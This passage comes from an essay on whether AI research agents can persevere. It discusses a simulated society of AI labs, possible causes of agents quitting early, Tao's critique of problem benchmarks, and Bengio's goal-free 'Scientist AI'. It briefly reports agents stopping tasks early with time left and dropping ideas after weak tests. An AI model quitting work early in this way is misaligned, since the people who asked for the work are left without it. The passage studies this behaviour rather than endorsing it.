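The less promising method can then survive for years, even if none of its supporters would have stayed with it out of love for the truth. A community can also affect whether one person's persistence counts as perseverance. On King's account, a researcher with little hope of finding a cure may be intransigent if she works alone but persevering if she belongs to a large effort with a good chance of finding one.

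Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, built a community of this kind from about ten thousand AI agents. A few hundred of them are principal investigators, who propose projects and direct the rest. Some investigators are mavericks, who propose risky work. Others are followers, who extend results that already look promising, or skeptics, who compete for funds to replicate or refute other groups' findings. Three AI judges score the proposals, and the highest-scoring ones receive computing time. A human "mayor" sets budgets and writes calls for proposals but assigns no tasks. An investigator can decline a call by arguing that the work is not worth doing, and a lab loses no funding over a negative result.

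The mayor asked for better ways to train language models. One lab reported a small gain from growing a model out of a smaller trained one, but said it could not tell whether the computing used to train the small model should count. Another lab later rebuilt the experiment with that computing included and found a larger gain, equivalent to about 30% less computing for the same quality. Other labs tested the claim and did not all agree, so the mayor opened a call to settle it, which kept the question under study without any one agent having to persist with it.

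In another test, Asaria and colleagues asked a group to prove tighter limits on a Ramsey number, with proofs simple enough to check by hand. This number is the fewest people a gathering needs to guarantee that it includes five who all know one another or five who are all strangers. The group found no such proof, did not fabricate one, and reported where each method got stuck.

These results support Kitcher's view, but they do not isolate the effect of the institutions. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their society with the same agents working without it, and outsiders have not reviewed its papers. The mayor wrote each later call in response to the labs' findings, so some of the persistence was human. The agents may also be less varied than a human community. The judge who assessed boldness scored proposals about twelve points lower out of 100 than the other two judges, either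 because that judge was too harsh or because few proposals were bold.

A community also needs rules that reward honest failures and refutations, and in this case people who cared about the results wrote those rules. Kitcher's reply therefore still depends on someone's motive, though not the individual researcher's. The claim that the inquirer must have a motivated disposition is too strong. More plausibly, where no test can identify a good answer, someone involved in the process, perhaps only its designer, has to care whether the answer is right.

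### Other explanations for quitting

Even if research did need the disposition to persevere, it would be hard to show that AI scientists lack it, because the evidence is mostly about behaviour, such as dropping ideas after weak tests or keeping hypotheses that the data contradict. A person who behaved like this might lack perseverance, but might also have bad incentives, a failing memory, a poor sense of time or no useful feedback. AI agents can have all of these other problems.

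| Possible cause | What should help | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards work that looks finished | Rewarding honest reports of failure and well-judged changes of direction | No direct test |
| The agent loses part of its record | More reliable memory | Crashes erased some memory in the shadow evaluations, but a run in another scaffold failed in similar ways |
| The agent judges time badly | Regular reminders of the time and money left | Agents could check both at any point and still stopped early |
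| The agent cannot tell whether its work is improving | A reliable automatic checker | Some agents work steadily for hours on scored tasks, while others stop early even there |

If training causes the agents' lack of persistence, the fault is not permanent. Human scientists who must publish several papers a year also avoid hard problems, and their critics usually blame the incentives before the scientists' characters. Developers might make agents more persistent by changing what training rewards, without settling whether the agents love the truth.

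Memory loss would be an even better excuse for not persevering. A person with amnesia who never returns to a project has not shown a lack of resolve, because they can't return to something they don't remember.

Agents may stop with days to spare because they overestimate how long their work will take. Models learn from text about human work, in which building and testing a new method may take weeks. An agent that can do the same work in an hour may therefore badly underestimate how much it could still attempt in the remaining hundred hours. Showing it a clock would not correct this, because it would still overestimate how long each task takes.

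The lack of a checker is harder to assess because it supports both sides. Systems built on language models have kept working on proofs for days when Lean could identify the steps that failed, which suggests that they can continue but need a signal to guide them. But perseverance is most valuable when a researcher has no such signal, and Brahe worked for decades without one. An agent that keeps going only when a program is scoring it does not fit King's definition, even apart from motive.

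A system could also have a disposition that is missing from its base model. Yu and colleagues' scaffold made agents revise their beliefs more often without any change to the base model.

None of this evidence shows whether AI scientists are motivated by a desire for truth. Marchal and colleagues note that scholars still dispute whether AI systems have justified beliefs in the way people do. No experiment in this field can yet distinguish an agent that wants the truth from one that has learned to act as if it did. Many AI scientists in 2026 do not behave with perseverance on open-ended questions, though this may soon change. The claim that they also lack the motive is plausible but unproven.

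### If research aims at understanding

The five-step argument assumes that the goal of research is to find answers. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, reject that assumption for their own subject. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

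In separate remarks reported by Chuma and colleagues, Tao said that solving a well-known problem normally leads to talks, workshops, collaborations and new questions, but that less of this happens when the solver prompted a model and cannot answer questions about the result. In July 2026, for example, an announcement presented a counterexample, found with help from Anthropic's Fable model, to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain polynomial functions can be reversed. A short calculation confirms that the counterexample works, but Tao remarked that, presented this way, it looked like a "massive miracle", and he wrote an explanation as an exercise for himself.

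If the goal of research is understanding, people need perseverance even when a machine has supplied the answer. Nobody can understand a proof for someone else, and working through a hard one takes long effort and many wrong turns. Rubinstein's guide to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is one such effort, and a faster AI scientist would create more work of this kind. On this view, AI scientists might do their part very well but could not finish the research without people who persevere.

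This reply applies less well outside mathematics. A patient who needs a drug would rather take one that works than wait until someone can explain how. Even in mathematics, people need not do all the explaining themselves. Rubinstein had help from AI systems, and if these became good teachers, the remaining human effort might be modest. The reply also doesn't show that the effort must come from a love of truth, since a student who studies a proof only to pass an exam can still understand it.

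These views have different implications for the "Scientist AI" that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. To avoid the danger of a capable agent pursuing aims that people do not share, it would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world. It would only form theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities. If good research requires a motivated inquirer, such a system could not do the hardest research alone unless someone added the goals that Bengio wants to leave out. If reliable behaviour is enough, it might need only a program that repeatedly queries it for the next experiment to run, although a program that pursued one question for months could turn the whole system into an agent. Pritchard's view suits the proposal well, because people would still provide both the perseverance and the final judgement. On Kitcher's view, the persistence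 could come from the laboratories that use the system, provided they do not all follow its most confident advice. If research aims at understanding, the system's theories would matter more than its predictions, but only if people could understand them.
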